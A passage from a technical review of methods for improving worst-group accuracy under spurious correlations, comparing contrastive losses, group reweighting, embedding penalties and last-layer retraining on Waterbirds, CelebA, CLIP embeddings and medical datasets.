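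| Choice of negatives | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different label only | 82.2 | 95.6 | 79.2 | 89.5 |
| Same prediction only | 86.1 | 93.6 | 75.0 | 88.2 |
| Both (Correct-N-Contrast) | 88.5 | 90.9 | 88.8 | 89.9 |

Choosing both positives and negatives by label alone gave 62.3% on Waterbirds. The positives seem to account for about 20 points of the improvement and the negatives for another 6. The negatives matter more on CelebA, where they add almost 10 points to the version with different-label negatives. These figures include the batches' effect on the classification loss, because changing the sampling rule also changes how many images come from each group.

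The second rule's accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds is surprisingly high. Among training images with a water background, 85% show waterbirds, so most "negatives" for a waterbird on water would also be waterbirds on water, and the loss would push apart images from the same group. Perhaps accuracy stays high because the classification loss still holds each class together. On CelebA, the rule seems less dependable, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points over three runs.

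Ignoring labels when aligning the groups does much more damage. Domain-adversarial training (DANN) trains the embeddings so that a second network cannot predict an image's background from them. With inferred backgrounds, it got 37.4% on the worst group of Waterbirds, well below ERM. Its goal conflicts with the task because waterbirds make up 85% of the training images with water and 1.6% of those with land. A perfect bird classifier must therefore predict "waterbird" more often on water, which it cannot do if the embeddings have the same distribution on both backgrounds. Aligning embeddings within each class avoids this conflict.

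Three other design choices affected worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. It fell from 88.5% to 85.2% when only the original anchor was compared with its positives and negatives, and to 82.4% when the contrastive loss was applied to a separate projection head. The second drop supports the concern that a projection head can remove background information while the classifier's input keeps it. Training the network on the contrastive loss first and then fitting the classifier with the network frozen gave 84.0%. If the network was not frozen in the second step, the classification loss undid the contrastive training, and the gap between average and worst-group accuracy became nearly as large as with ERM.

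Raising the contrastive loss weight $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.8 increased worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST from 70.4% to 77.4%, with standard deviations of about 2.5 points. This is the best evidence that the contrastive term helps beyond the effect of the balanced batches, though no run used $\lambda = 0$.

### When the guesses about the attribute are wrong

The attributes inferred from the ERM model matched the true ones for 94.7% of images on Waterbirds and 84.0% on CelebA. If these figures refer to the training images, a model that recognised only the bird would do about as well on Waterbirds, because bird and background match in 95% of the images. On CelebA, treating blond people as women and everyone else as men would be right only 55% of the time, so the 84.0% does show that the clusters correspond to gender.

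To test the effect of errors, Zhang and colleagues took the true colour labels in Colored MNIST and replaced each one at random with probability $p$. They also gave the resulting labels to JTT.

| $p$ | JTT, worst group | Correct-N-Contrast, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 | 80.6 |
| 0.01 | 70.2 | 76.5 |
| 0.1 | 53.8 | 61.3 |
| 0.25 | 43.6 | 53.2 |

Even 1% is a lot of noise here, because only about 240 training images really break the colour pattern, and random replacement at $p = 0.01$ makes about 380 ordinary images look as if they do. At $p = 0.25$, about 9,600 ordinary images look that way. Both methods still do far better than ERM, which gets 0%.

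Correct-N-Contrast may degrade more slowly than JTT because many wrong guesses only produce pairs that help little. If a wrongly labelled image becomes a positive, the loss pulls together two images with the same colour, which does little to break the correlation, but they still share a digit class. JTT repeats the wrongly labelled images, which increases the influence of the majority groups again. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

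### Using the true groups

Correct-N-Contrast beat group DRO by an average of 0.9 points over three datasets when it used the true attribute instead of the guesses. Most of that lead came from Colored MNIST, where it scored 80.6% to group DRO's 78.5%, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 4.5 points. Its leads on Waterbirds (90.1% to 89.9%) and CelebA (89.2% to 88.9%) are also within the reported spread. Group DRO had reached 91.4% on Waterbirds in 2019, so these results give no good reason to prefer the contrastive method when group labels are available. No run combined the two methods, so the results don't show what cross-group pairs would add to group DRO.

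Hong and Yang had already used known attributes to choose pairs in *Unbiased Classification through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning* (2021). Their bias-contrastive loss uses as positives only examples that share the anchor's label but differ from it in the spurious attribute. They combine it with a classification loss that corrects for how common each label is given the attribute. For a Waterbirds image with a water background, the correction adds $\log 0.85$ to the network's score for "waterbird" and $\log 0.15$ to its score for "landbird" during training, but not at test time. Because the correction already accounts for the evidence the background gives about the label, learning to use the background reduces the training loss less. The correction has a similar effect to group weights, so using the two losses together is close to combining reweighting with contrastive learning.

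### Comparing group means instead of pairs

SCER, the method in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, compares group means instead of pairs of examples. It penalises a classifier for relying on $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, the difference in means between backgrounds within a class, and rewards it for relying on $\Delta_{\text{core}}$, the difference in means between classes on the same background.

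The derivation assumes that the embeddings of each group follow a normal distribution with the same covariance $\Sigma$, and that changing the background shifts both classes by the same amount. Let $\beta$ be the weights of a two-class linear classifier, which scores an embedding $h$ as $\beta\cdot h$. The scores then have the same standard deviation in every group, $s = \sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma\beta}$. Measured in standard deviations, the shifts in the average score are

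$$u_{\text{core}} = \frac{\beta\cdot\Delta_{\text{core}}}{s}, \qquad u_{\text{spur}} = \frac{\beta\cdot\Delta_{\text{spur}}}{s}.$$

Now suppose that the training set contains only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Their average scores differ by $u_{\text{core}}+u_{\text{spur}}$, and the threshold lies halfway between them. Moving the waterbirds to land lowers their average score by $u_{\text{spur}}$, which leaves it only $(u_{\text{core}}-u_{\text{spur}})/2$ above the threshold. The error rates are therefore

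$$\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac12(u_{\text{core}}+u_{\text{spur}})\right) \text{ with the usual background}, \qquad \Phi\!\left(\tfrac12(u_{\text{spur}}-u_{\text{core}})\right) \text{ with the other one}.$$

In the earlier example, where $u_{\text{core}} = 2$ and $u_{\text{spur}} = 1$, removing the spurious part roughly halves the worst group's error but raises the majority's from 6.7% to 16%. This is one reason average accuracy often falls when worst-group accuracy rises.

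The penalty depends on how much the classifier uses the difference between group means, so the means can stay far apart without raising it if the classifier's weights are perpendicular to that difference. SCER's training formula also differs from the derivation because it averages over one weight vector per class, although only the difference between those vectors affects a two-class prediction. Adding the same vector to both can lower the penalty without changing any prediction, so a lower penalty does not necessarily mean that the classifier relies less on the background.

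SCER keeps the group weights by using group DRO as its classification loss, and it reduces to group DRO when both penalty coefficients are zero. Each group mean counts equally in the penalty, however few images it summarises, so majority pairs cannot dominate as they do in SupCon. But a small group's mean is noisy. For example, a random batch of 108 Waterbirds images contains on average 1.3 waterbirds on land.

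The penalty helped most when a group was very rare. The experiments used a two-class version of Colored MNIST with a quarter of the labels flipped, which limits accuracy to about 75%. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Images with the usual colour | Smallest training group | Group DRO | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3,002 | 73.1 ± 0.1 | 73.6 ± 0.2 |
| 90% | 1,469 | 72.7 ± 0.3 | 73.0 ± 0.1 |
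| 95% | 731 | 70.7 ± 0.2 | 72.8 ± 0.3 |
| 99% | 138 | 38.7 ± 0.8 | 56.0 ± 2.2 |
| One group removed | 0 | 44.1 ± 6.2 | 59.6 ± 1.0 |

With an 80% correlation, group DRO is near the limit, but at 99% SCER leads by 17 points. Group weights cannot help a group with no training examples, but SCER can still estimate the effect of colour from the other class, which has both colours. This works if colour shifts the embeddings of both classes in a similar way, which is probably true for coloured digits but less certain for photographs.

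At 95%, removing either part of the penalty lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 71.6%, still above group DRO. Measuring lengths without adjusting for the covariance gave 70.0%, slightly below group DRO, so the method depends on more than comparing means.

The gains on photographs are smaller. SCER beat group DRO with early stopping by 91.7% to 90.7% on Waterbirds and by 91.9% to 90.6% on CelebA. On MultiNLI it won by 77.9% to 73.5%, but Sagawa and colleagues had already reached 77.7% there with group DRO. The CelebA results leave the role of the penalty unclear. The baseline with both coefficients at zero scores 89.0% on the worst group, and its figures are identical to those that SCER's main comparison takes from the benchmark of Yang and colleagues. SCER's own runs gave 91.0% without the spurious penalty, and 90.9% and 90.7% with its coefficient set to 0.5 and 1. Part of the gain may therefore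 come from differences in training rather than from the penalty.

SCER can also use inferred groups. When EIIL assigned over 95% of examples to the right group, SCER's average test accuracy on Colored MNIST was 72.6%, compared with 68.2% for group DRO on the same groups. When only about 70% of the assignments were right, SCER reached 65.1% and group DRO 54.6%. SCER's accuracy may have fallen less because a group mean changes gradually as wrong examples enter it.

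### When the attribute remains in the embedding

*BiasFlow* tests whether group DRO removes the spurious attribute from the embeddings or only keeps the final layer from using it. The experiment freezes a trained 18-layer network and fits a new final layer to the ordinary, unbalanced CelebA data. A separate linear classifier, called a probe, tries to predict gender from the same embeddings. Some of the networks trained with an extra penalty,

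$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{y}\frac{\|\mu_{y,1}-\mu_{y,0}\|^2}{d},$$

where $\mu_{y,1}$ and $\mu_{y,0}$ are the mean embeddings of the two groups in class $y$, $C$ is the number of classes and $d$ is the number of embedding dimensions. Unlike SCER, this acts on the distance between the means, whatever the classifier's weights are.

| Training of the network | Worst group, original final layer | Worst group, new final layer | Gender probe |
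|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9 | 40.0 | 93.2 |
| ERM + penalty | 54.6 | 44.6 | 80.0 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 | 40.7 | 92.5 |
| Group DRO + penalty | 88.0 | 64.1 | 72.2 |

Group DRO doubled ERM's worst-group accuracy, but gender could be predicted from its embeddings almost as well as from ERM's. A new final layer also performed no better on Group DRO's embeddings than on ERM's. High worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the embeddings exclude information about the attribute. Conversely, detecting gender with a probe doesn't prove that the original final layer uses it. Gender information in the embeddings matters most if someone reuses the network and fits a new classifier to biased data.

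The penalty made the embeddings less open to this problem but did not remove gender from them. For same-label examples from the two groups, the average squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\|h-h'\|^2 = \|\mu_{y,1}-\mu_{y,0}\|^2 + \text{the spread within each group}.$$

The penalty reduces only the first term. Two groups with the same mean can still differ in spread or shape, which a classifier could detect.

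These experiments also show how much a penalty on embeddings adds to group DRO, which is similar to the question about the contrastive loss. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 1.7 points on CelebA with the 18-layer network, 0.5 with a 50-layer one, and 1.1 on Waterbirds. In all three cases, *BiasFlow* chose checkpoints by worst-group accuracy on validation data. On two other tasks, where it chose them by average accuracy, the gains were about 13 points. A regulariser seems to add more when the checkpoint was not chosen for the worst group, as in Kutsuna's experiments. One of the two large gains needs checking, because the published table has identical figures for overall and worst-group accuracy.

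Removing information about gender also affected related features. With group DRO, the penalty lowered a probe's accuracy at detecting lipstick from 88.4% to 67.8% and heavy make-up from 85.5% to 70.2%. Its accuracy at detecting blurry images and narrow eyes, which have almost no correlation with gender, changed by half a percentage point or less. Losing this information is harmless for predicting hair colour but could matter if the network is later used for another task.

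The protection also depends on freezing the network. After 30 more epochs of ordinary training on the biased data, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 42.6%. When the original training included the penalty, it fell from 88.0% to 44.4%.

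## Contrastive heads on frozen pretrained encoders

Many people who use a large pretrained encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into an embedding, keep it frozen and train only a small head on its embeddings. They do this either to save computation or because a company offers the encoder only through a service that returns embeddings. The head cannot change what the encoder has extracted from an image, so a contrastive loss can change less than it could in a network that is still learning its features. A linear classifier trained on the same embeddings with group weights is a fairly strong alternative that takes little compute.

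Most of this work uses CLIP, a pair of encoders for images and text. OpenAI trained it on more than 400 million captioned images, with a contrastive loss that gives each image a high similarity to its own caption. CLIP can classify images without further training (zero-shot classification). The user embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a waterbird" for each class, then picks the class whose phrase has the highest cosine similarity to the image.

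Group weights are more reliable with a frozen encoder than in a large network that fits every training example, because a linear classifier on a few hundred features per image has few parameters and the penalty on those parameters is easy to tune. In the *SpurCon* experiments, inverse-frequency weights raised such a classifier's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 58.1% to 79.4%. This gain did not require a contrastive loss, so adding one is useful only if it provides a benefit that the weights do not.

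### How a head changes a linear classifier

A regularised linear classifier prefers features that vary a lot, and in many datasets the spurious attribute is one of them. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show where the preference comes from. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the embeddings along their $k$-th principal direction, and let $v_k$ be the change in the classifier's score when an embedding moves by one standard deviation in that direction. The usual penalty on the classifier's weights $w$ is then

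$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

If the background direction has a variance of 25 and the bird direction a variance of 1, the penalty for moving the score by a given amount is 25 times smaller along the background direction. Whitening removes this difference by rescaling the embeddings so that every direction has a variance of 1. Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 examples with a spurious feature that matched the label 90% of the time. Whitening, which needs no group labels, gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer noise features than examples.

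A contrastive head can have a similar effect. Suppose that the head is an invertible matrix $W$, and that a linear classifier with weights $\beta$ takes its output. The score for an embedding $h$ is $\beta\cdot Wh = w\cdot h$ with $w = W^\top\beta$, so the head and the classifier together are still a linear classifier on the original embeddings. Only the penalty has changed:

$$\|\beta\|^2 = w^\top (W^\top W)^{-1} w.$$

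If contrastive training shrinks the background direction to a tenth of its length, the penalty for a given weight on the background becomes 100 times larger. A linear contrastive head is therefore literally a regulariser. It can change which classifier training chooses, but it cannot add classifiers that were not already available.

A head with a hidden layer can also learn curved boundaries between classes. If it beats a linear classifier, some of the gain may come from this flexibility, and the same head trained with an ordinary classification loss could have achieved that part of the gain.

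### Three early methods for CLIP

In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) trained an adapter, a network with one hidden layer that maps each CLIP embedding to a new one. The adapter had about 1% as many parameters as the ResNet-50 networks in earlier work. The method used CLIP's zero-shot errors in place of group labels, much as Correct-N-Contrast uses the errors of an ERM model. Each anchor was an image that CLIP misclassified, and its positives were images of the same class that CLIP classified correctly. The negatives were the images from other classes with the highest cosine similarity to the anchor.

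The adapter's contrastive loss was SupCon with cosine similarity and only one positive at a time in the denominator. A second loss, for classification, pulled each image towards the text embedding of its class. In this second loss, Zhang and Ré repeated the misclassified images until there were as many of them as correctly classified ones, which amounts to reweighting the inferred groups.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder and with a larger vision transformer (ViT). For the balanced linear classifier, it shows the better result from either discarding examples of the larger inferred group or repeating examples of the smaller one.

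| Head | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 36.6 | 25.7 | 74.0 | 62.1 |
| Linear | 7.9 | 65.9 | 11.9 | 28.3 |
| Linear, inferred groups balanced | 63.9 | 65.9 | 89.6 | 83.7 |
| Adapter, classification loss only | 60.8 | 78.4 | 36.1 | 36.7 |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 | 86.9 | 90.0 | 84.6 |

On CelebA, the contrastive adapter was less than a point better than the balanced linear classifier. On Waterbirds it was about 20 points better, but it had both a hidden layer and a contrastive loss, and the linear classifier had neither. With the ViT, even the ordinary adapter, trained without balancing, did much better on Waterbirds than the balanced linear classifier. The comparison does not include a balanced adapter without the contrastive loss, so it does not show how much the loss contributed.

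The contrastive adapter did worse than the ordinary one on two datasets whose groups did not come from a spurious correlation. On Living-17, where the groups are animal subtypes in nearly equal numbers, it reached 62.0% with the ResNet-50 encoder, compared with 70.7% for the ordinary adapter. On CIFAR-10.02, which mixes images from two sources, it reached 60.7%, compared with 68.8%. Zhang and Ré note that contrastive adapters did better on data with spurious correlations, while other approaches, such as ordinary adapters, worked better with balanced groups.

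Other researchers later got worse results with the method. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) reports 69.9% on Waterbirds and only 64.0% on CelebA with CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, whereas Zhang and Ré had reported 90.0% on CelebA. In the *SpurCon* experiments, contrastive adapters reached 77.7% on Waterbirds, slightly less than the group-weighted linear classifier. The method may need careful tuning, which would make a small head less appealing.

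Contrastive feature recalibration, an alternative proposed by You et al., trains only CLIP's final projection layer. They first trained this layer with an ordinary classification loss and used the training images it misclassified as anchors. The positives for each anchor were images of its class that the pretrained model classified correctly, plus a running average of their embeddings as an estimate of the class centre. Adding this average raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 3.9 points with the ResNet-50 encoder. Negatives drawn at random from other classes did slightly better than the nearest ones, which Zhang and Ré had preferred.

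A second loss covered all the training images. For an image with output $u$, positives $u_p$ and negatives $u_n$, it was simply

$$-\sum_p \cos(u,u_p) + \sum_n \cos(u,u_n).$$

This loss adds negatives to the attraction-only cosine penalty. Including it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.7% to 76.9% with the ResNet-50 encoder and from 87.1% to 88.2% with the ViT. However, the runs without it used only the misclassified images as anchors, so the improvement may come from training on more images rather than from the form of the loss.

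In experiments by You et al., recalibration outperformed the other methods trained without group labels, but it usually did worse than deep feature reweighting (DFR), which uses group labels to fit a linear last layer to group-balanced data. Across four datasets and two encoders, DFR had the higher worst-group accuracy in six of eight comparisons, by as much as 8.6 points on CelebA with the ResNet-50 encoder. Recalibration was ahead by 3.7 points on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 and by 1.4 points on MetaShift with the ViT.

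Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, aimed to represent the background separately from the class, so that a classifier could tell them apart, rather than to remove it. They also trained only CLIP's projection layers, and added several contrastive losses to CLIP's own. One pulled together images of the same class. Another pulled together images with the same background and pushed apart images with different backgrounds. This second loss pushes a waterbird on land away from a waterbird on water, the opposite of what cross-group pairs do.

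Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 23 points higher than ERM's with the ResNet-50 encoder and 32 points higher with the ViT. Nearly all of the gain came from fine-tuning with CLIP's original loss, which alone reached 77.1% and 89.7%. Adding the other losses raised these figures to at most 77.5% and 90.5%. Group DRO reached 90.8% with the ViT.

The added losses had a clearer effect on which parts of the image the model used. Yang, Nushi and colleagues scored how well a heat map of the image regions supporting the correct class matched the bird's position. For the worst group with the ResNet-50 encoder, plain fine-tuning lowered this score from 0.48 to 0.13, while fine-tuning with the background loss on images reached 0.59. Two models with almost the same worst-group accuracy can therefore use quite different parts of the image.

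### SpurCon and its three kinds of pair

*SpurCon* (August 2026) compares a contrastive head with a group-weighted linear classifier on the same frozen embeddings, a comparison that earlier work mostly lacked. It uses CLIP embeddings for Waterbirds. For two medical datasets, it uses embeddings from BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on medical images. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious attribute is the presence of a medical device such as a chest tube. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a tube, so the tube often appears in X-rays of patients who have already been diagnosed. In ISIC 2020, the task is to detect malignant skin lesions, and the spurious attribute is the presence of a ruler in the picture.

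To estimate the spurious attribute on Waterbirds, the method averages the embeddings of the 20 hand-labelled images with water backgrounds, half of them waterbirds and half landbirds, and does the same for land backgrounds. Because both averages have the same mix of birds, the difference between them mainly reflects the background. The method then assigns every other image the background whose average has the higher cosine similarity to that image's embedding. The area under the ROC curve for these estimates was 95.4% on Waterbirds, 97.3% on CheXpert and 80.9% on ISIC, where 100% means perfect separation and 50% means chance.

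The contrastive loss then sorts an anchor's positives into three sets using the class, the estimated attribute and an identity label. The identity is the patient in the medical datasets and the bird species in Waterbirds.

| Set | Identity | Spurious attribute | Weight $\alpha_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same | different | 4 |
| 2 | same | same | 2 |
| 3 | different | either | 1 |

If $P_k(i)$ is the $k$-th set for anchor $i$, and $\pi_{ij}$ is again example $j$'s share of the anchor's total similarity to the batch, the loss is

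$$L_i = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{\alpha_k}{|P_k(i)|}\sum_{j\in P_k(i)}\log\pi_{ij}.$$

The 4:2:1 weights apply to whole sets, so the weights of individual pairs can differ by much more. If an anchor has 2 positives in the first set, 4 in the second and 100 in the third, the weights per pair are 2, 0.5 and 0.01. The first set has 57% of the total weight but contains 2% of the pairs.

A batch must contain suitable pairs for this to work. For Waterbirds, the sampler puts images of the same species together. For the medical datasets, where some groups are very rare, it balances the groups instead.

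Contrastive training updates only the head, a small network with up to three layers. A logistic regression then makes predictions from the head's outputs. The regression weights the estimated groups by inverse frequency on CheXpert and ISIC, but uses no group weights on Waterbirds. These weights cannot change the head's outputs, because the regression is fitted after contrastive training ends.

The table compares the results. The contrastive figures are averages over five runs, and the linear classifiers give the same result every time.

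| Dataset | Linear, worst group | Group-weighted linear, worst group | Contrastive head, worst group | Group-weighted linear, average | Contrastive head, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.1 | 79.4 | 87.1 ± 0.8 | 88.6 | 94.5 |
| CheXpert | 35.6 | 71.0 | 73.0 ± 0.6 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| ISIC 2020 | 0.0 | 58.6 | 65.0 ± 3.8 | 74.8 | 80.3 |

The contrastive head did better on all three datasets without lowering average accuracy. On CheXpert the gain was only two points, and the area under the ROC curve rose only from 88.8% to 88.9%. The two models therefore ranked the X-rays about equally well, and the gain could come from a slightly better placed threshold.

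On ISIC, the unweighted classifier classified almost every lesion as harmless, which gave it an average accuracy of 98.2% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. With group weights, worst-group accuracy was 58.6%, which corresponds to 366 of the 625 harmless lesions photographed with a ruler. No whole number of images gives this percentage in either malignant group, so the worst group was no longer a malignant one. The weights had led the classifier to classify many harmless lesions as malignant. The contrastive head reduced these errors overall, since average accuracy rose by 5.5 points and nearly all the test images show harmless lesions.

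The lead on ISIC depends on the quality of the estimated attributes. Worst-group accuracy fell to 58.9% when 20% of the hand-made labels were wrong, only 0.3 points above the linear classifier, and to 54.7% when 20% of the estimated labels were wrong. The linear classifier used uncorrupted labels in both comparisons.

These gains may not all come from the contrastive loss, because the head has hidden layers and the linear classifier does not. No run trained the same head with a group-weighted classification loss to check this. The published comparisons with JTT and DFR are even less direct, because their results come from training a ResNet-50 instead of using the frozen CLIP or BiomedCLIP embeddings.

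### What patient or species identity adds

Two X-rays of one patient, with and without a chest tube, differ less in other ways than X-rays of two different patients. To see why this might help, suppose that an embedding is the sum of a class part, an identity part, an attribute part and random noise, all independent. Let $\delta$ be the shift between the two values of the attribute, and let $V_{\text{id}}$ and $V_{\text{noise}}$ be the total variances of the identity part and the noise. The average squared distance between two examples with the same class but different attributes is

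$$\|\delta\|^2 + 2V_{\text{noise}} \quad\text{for the same identity}, \qquad \|\delta\|^2 + 2V_{\text{noise}} + 2V_{\text{id}} \quad\text{for different identities}.$$

If $\|\delta\|^2 = 4$, $V_{\text{noise}} = 2$ and $V_{\text{id}} = 6$, the attribute accounts for half of the squared distance in matched pairs but only a fifth in unmatched ones. Pulling matched pairs together therefore acts more on the attribute, while pulling unmatched pairs together mostly removes differences between patients or species. Some of those differences may be useful. For instance, a head that made gulls and pelicans look alike could lose details that help it recognise a waterbird.

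The experiments don't test this argument directly. *SpurCon* varied the weights on a synthetic dataset where the task is to count holes in a shape, the spurious attribute is a striped or dotted background, and the identity is the shape's colour. These runs used the true attribute labels.

| Weights | Worst group |
|---|---|
| Plain SupCon | 61.2 ± 1.5 |
| All three sets equal | 60.3 ± 2.3 |
| Both same-identity sets favoured equally | 58.1 ± 2.4 |
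| Only same identity, different attribute favoured | 78.5 ± 3.4 |
| All three weights different | 80.7 ± 2.0 |

Favouring pairs with the same identity did not help by itself. The large gain came with extra weight on pairs that also differed in the attribute. But those pairs all had the same identity, so the table does not show whether cross-attribute pairs of different colours would have worked as well. A fair test would give all cross-attribute pairs the same extra weight, whatever their identity, but no experiment did this on the synthetic or real images.

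In the tuning runs on ISIC, weights of 4:2:1 gave a worst-group validation accuracy of 67.5%, and weights of 50,000:2:1 gave 67.7%. The second choice puts almost all the weight on matched cross-attribute pairs whenever an anchor has any, so here too the other two sets seem to matter little.

Identity labels are also extra information that the linear classifier did not receive. In Waterbirds, species names are much finer than the two classes and may account for part of the 7.7-point lead. In medicine, this information is easy to obtain because hospitals usually know which X-rays belong to the same patient, but its value depends on how many patients have images both with and without the spurious attribute.

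### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

A linear classifier can do much better when it is trained on balanced data. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced validation images, to find out what a network's embeddings contained after different training methods. On Waterbirds, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for ERM, while group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%.

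Izmailov and colleagues found that, on all the datasets they tried, methods designed for group robustness were at most one or two points better than ERM once both had a new last layer. They conclude that group DRO mainly learns a better last layer, not better features. Similarly, the best weight decay setting on CelebA raised the original ERM model's worst-group accuracy by about five points compared with no weight decay, but the network without weight decay did best after last-layer retraining.

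DFR also worked with encoders that had not been trained on the target dataset. On Waterbirds, it reached 88.2% with a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet, and 92.9% when the encoder was then trained on Waterbirds. With a larger encoder, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. That encoder's pretraining data, ImageNet-22k, already included many of the bird species as classes, so Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. On CelebA, training the encoder on the dataset still helped. The best frozen encoder reached 88.3%, and the best one trained on CelebA reached 92.2%.

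The 88.2% from an ordinary frozen ResNet-50 is slightly above the 87.1% of *SpurCon*, which used CLIP and a contrastive head. The group-weighted linear classifier on CLIP got 79.4%. Both the encoders and the data used to fit the classifiers differ. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. The weaker linear result may therefore be due to a shortage of rare examples rather than a limit of linear classifiers. A contrastive head can use each rare image in many pairs, which might help it learn more from the same 56 images, although it still sees no new ones.

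Retraining on separate data has no other special benefit. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why it had sometimes helped even without balanced groups. They first suspected class collapse, in which the training embeddings of each class merge around a point dominated by the majority group. New images, whose embeddings had not merged, might then lead to a better boundary. But collapse did not seem to occur within the usual number of epochs on any of their four datasets.

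Group balance explained the results better. Retraining on held-out data with the same group proportions as the training data did not improve on ERM, but retraining on better-balanced data raised worst-group accuracy sharply. Some methods balance the groups without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), for example, gives a held-out image more weight when the ERM model assigns a low probability to its correct class. A contrastive head that uses group labels should therefore be compared with a linear classifier fitted to equally well-balanced data.

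No last layer can recover information that the encoder never extracted. Zhang and Ré give the example of images that differ greatly from the pretraining data. A contrastive head on the same frozen embeddings has the same limit, so the encoder may need further training in such cases.

### Comparisons from late 2026

Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (October 2026) reported a large gain from a purely linear head in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*. They tested it mainly on UrbanCars, a vehicle dataset with two spurious attributes, the background and a second object in the picture. In CLIP's embeddings, two images with the same class and background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowered this to 0.589, and changing only the class lowered it to 0.584, so the background affected similarity almost as much as the vehicle class did.

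Pairs from different classes with very similar embeddings are therefore likely to share a spurious attribute. Among the 986 most similar of 16 million such pairs, 94.8% shared the background, the second object or both, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. This lets the method choose useful negatives without knowing what the spurious attributes are. It learns a matrix $W$ that pushes these pairs apart and pulls together same-class pairs with low similarity. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity after applying $W$, the loss for a pair is

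$$\max(0,\; s_{ij}-m_{\text{push}}) \quad\text{or}\quad \max(0,\; m_{\text{pull}}-s_{ij}),$$

depending on whether the classes differ or match. Each pair stops contributing once it passes its margin.

On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.7% for a linear classifier on the original embeddings to 81.2% with the matrix. The published percentages imply that the worst group has only 62 test images, but a 42-point gain is far too large to be due to sampling error. Extra flexibility cannot explain the gain either, because the head is linear, so the matrix mainly changes which linear classifier training produces.

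However, the baseline weighted classes rather than groups, so the experiment does not show whether the matrix beats group weights. On Waterbirds, the matrix raised worst-group accuracy from 73.7% to 80.0%. This is close to the 79.4% that *SpurCon* reported for a group-weighted linear classifier on CLIP embeddings, but the two experiments differ in too many details for a precise comparison. The matrix is most useful when nobody has identified the spurious attribute, since group weights can't be used then.

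Both parts of the loss were necessary. In a separate set of runs on UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy was 83.9% with both, 48.4% with only the push, and 6.5% with only the pull between same-class images. Using only the pull was thus much worse than leaving the embeddings alone. Without the margins, the pull alone reached 61.3%, so the damage depended on how the margins limited the pull.

Better group weights can also compete with contrastive heads. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) weights each training image using features from a pretrained network and a reference set of validation images. With a ResNet-50, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.31 for landbirds on land. That ratio is 33 to 1, compared with 62 to 1 for inverse-frequency weights. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.9%. It was still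 89.3% when the method used the whole validation set as its reference without group labels, though the method benefited from that set's balanced backgrounds. With features from SigLIP 2, another image-and-text model, accuracy was 87.9%.

The choice of encoder can matter more than the choice of head. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) fitted five kinds of linear classifier, none of them contrastive, to the embeddings of four frozen encoders. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of DFR ranged from 81.2% with an ERM-trained ResNet-50 to 94.9% with DINOv2, which was pretrained on images without labels. This difference of almost 14 points is larger than the gain from a contrastive head in any comparison in *SpurCon*.

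Octadion and colleagues were mainly interested in a different measure, how often a set of possible labels contains the correct one. Their models return such a set instead of a single prediction, and it should contain the correct label 90% of the time. The set includes every label whose score passes a threshold, which is chosen using calibration images. With one threshold for all groups, the sets from an ordinary classifier on CLIP embeddings contained the correct label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Separate thresholds for each group raised the worst group's figure to 85% without retraining.

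This worst-group coverage differed between training methods by up to 36 points under a single threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds. The guarantee for separate thresholds does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it would also apply to a contrastive head if the calibration and test images in each group come from the same distribution. Higher worst-group accuracy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reliable label sets, but it can make them more informative. For the ordinary classifier on CLIP embeddings, separate thresholds increased the worst group's average set size from 1.08 to 1.28 labels, so at least 28% of its sets included both kinds of bird and were uninformative.
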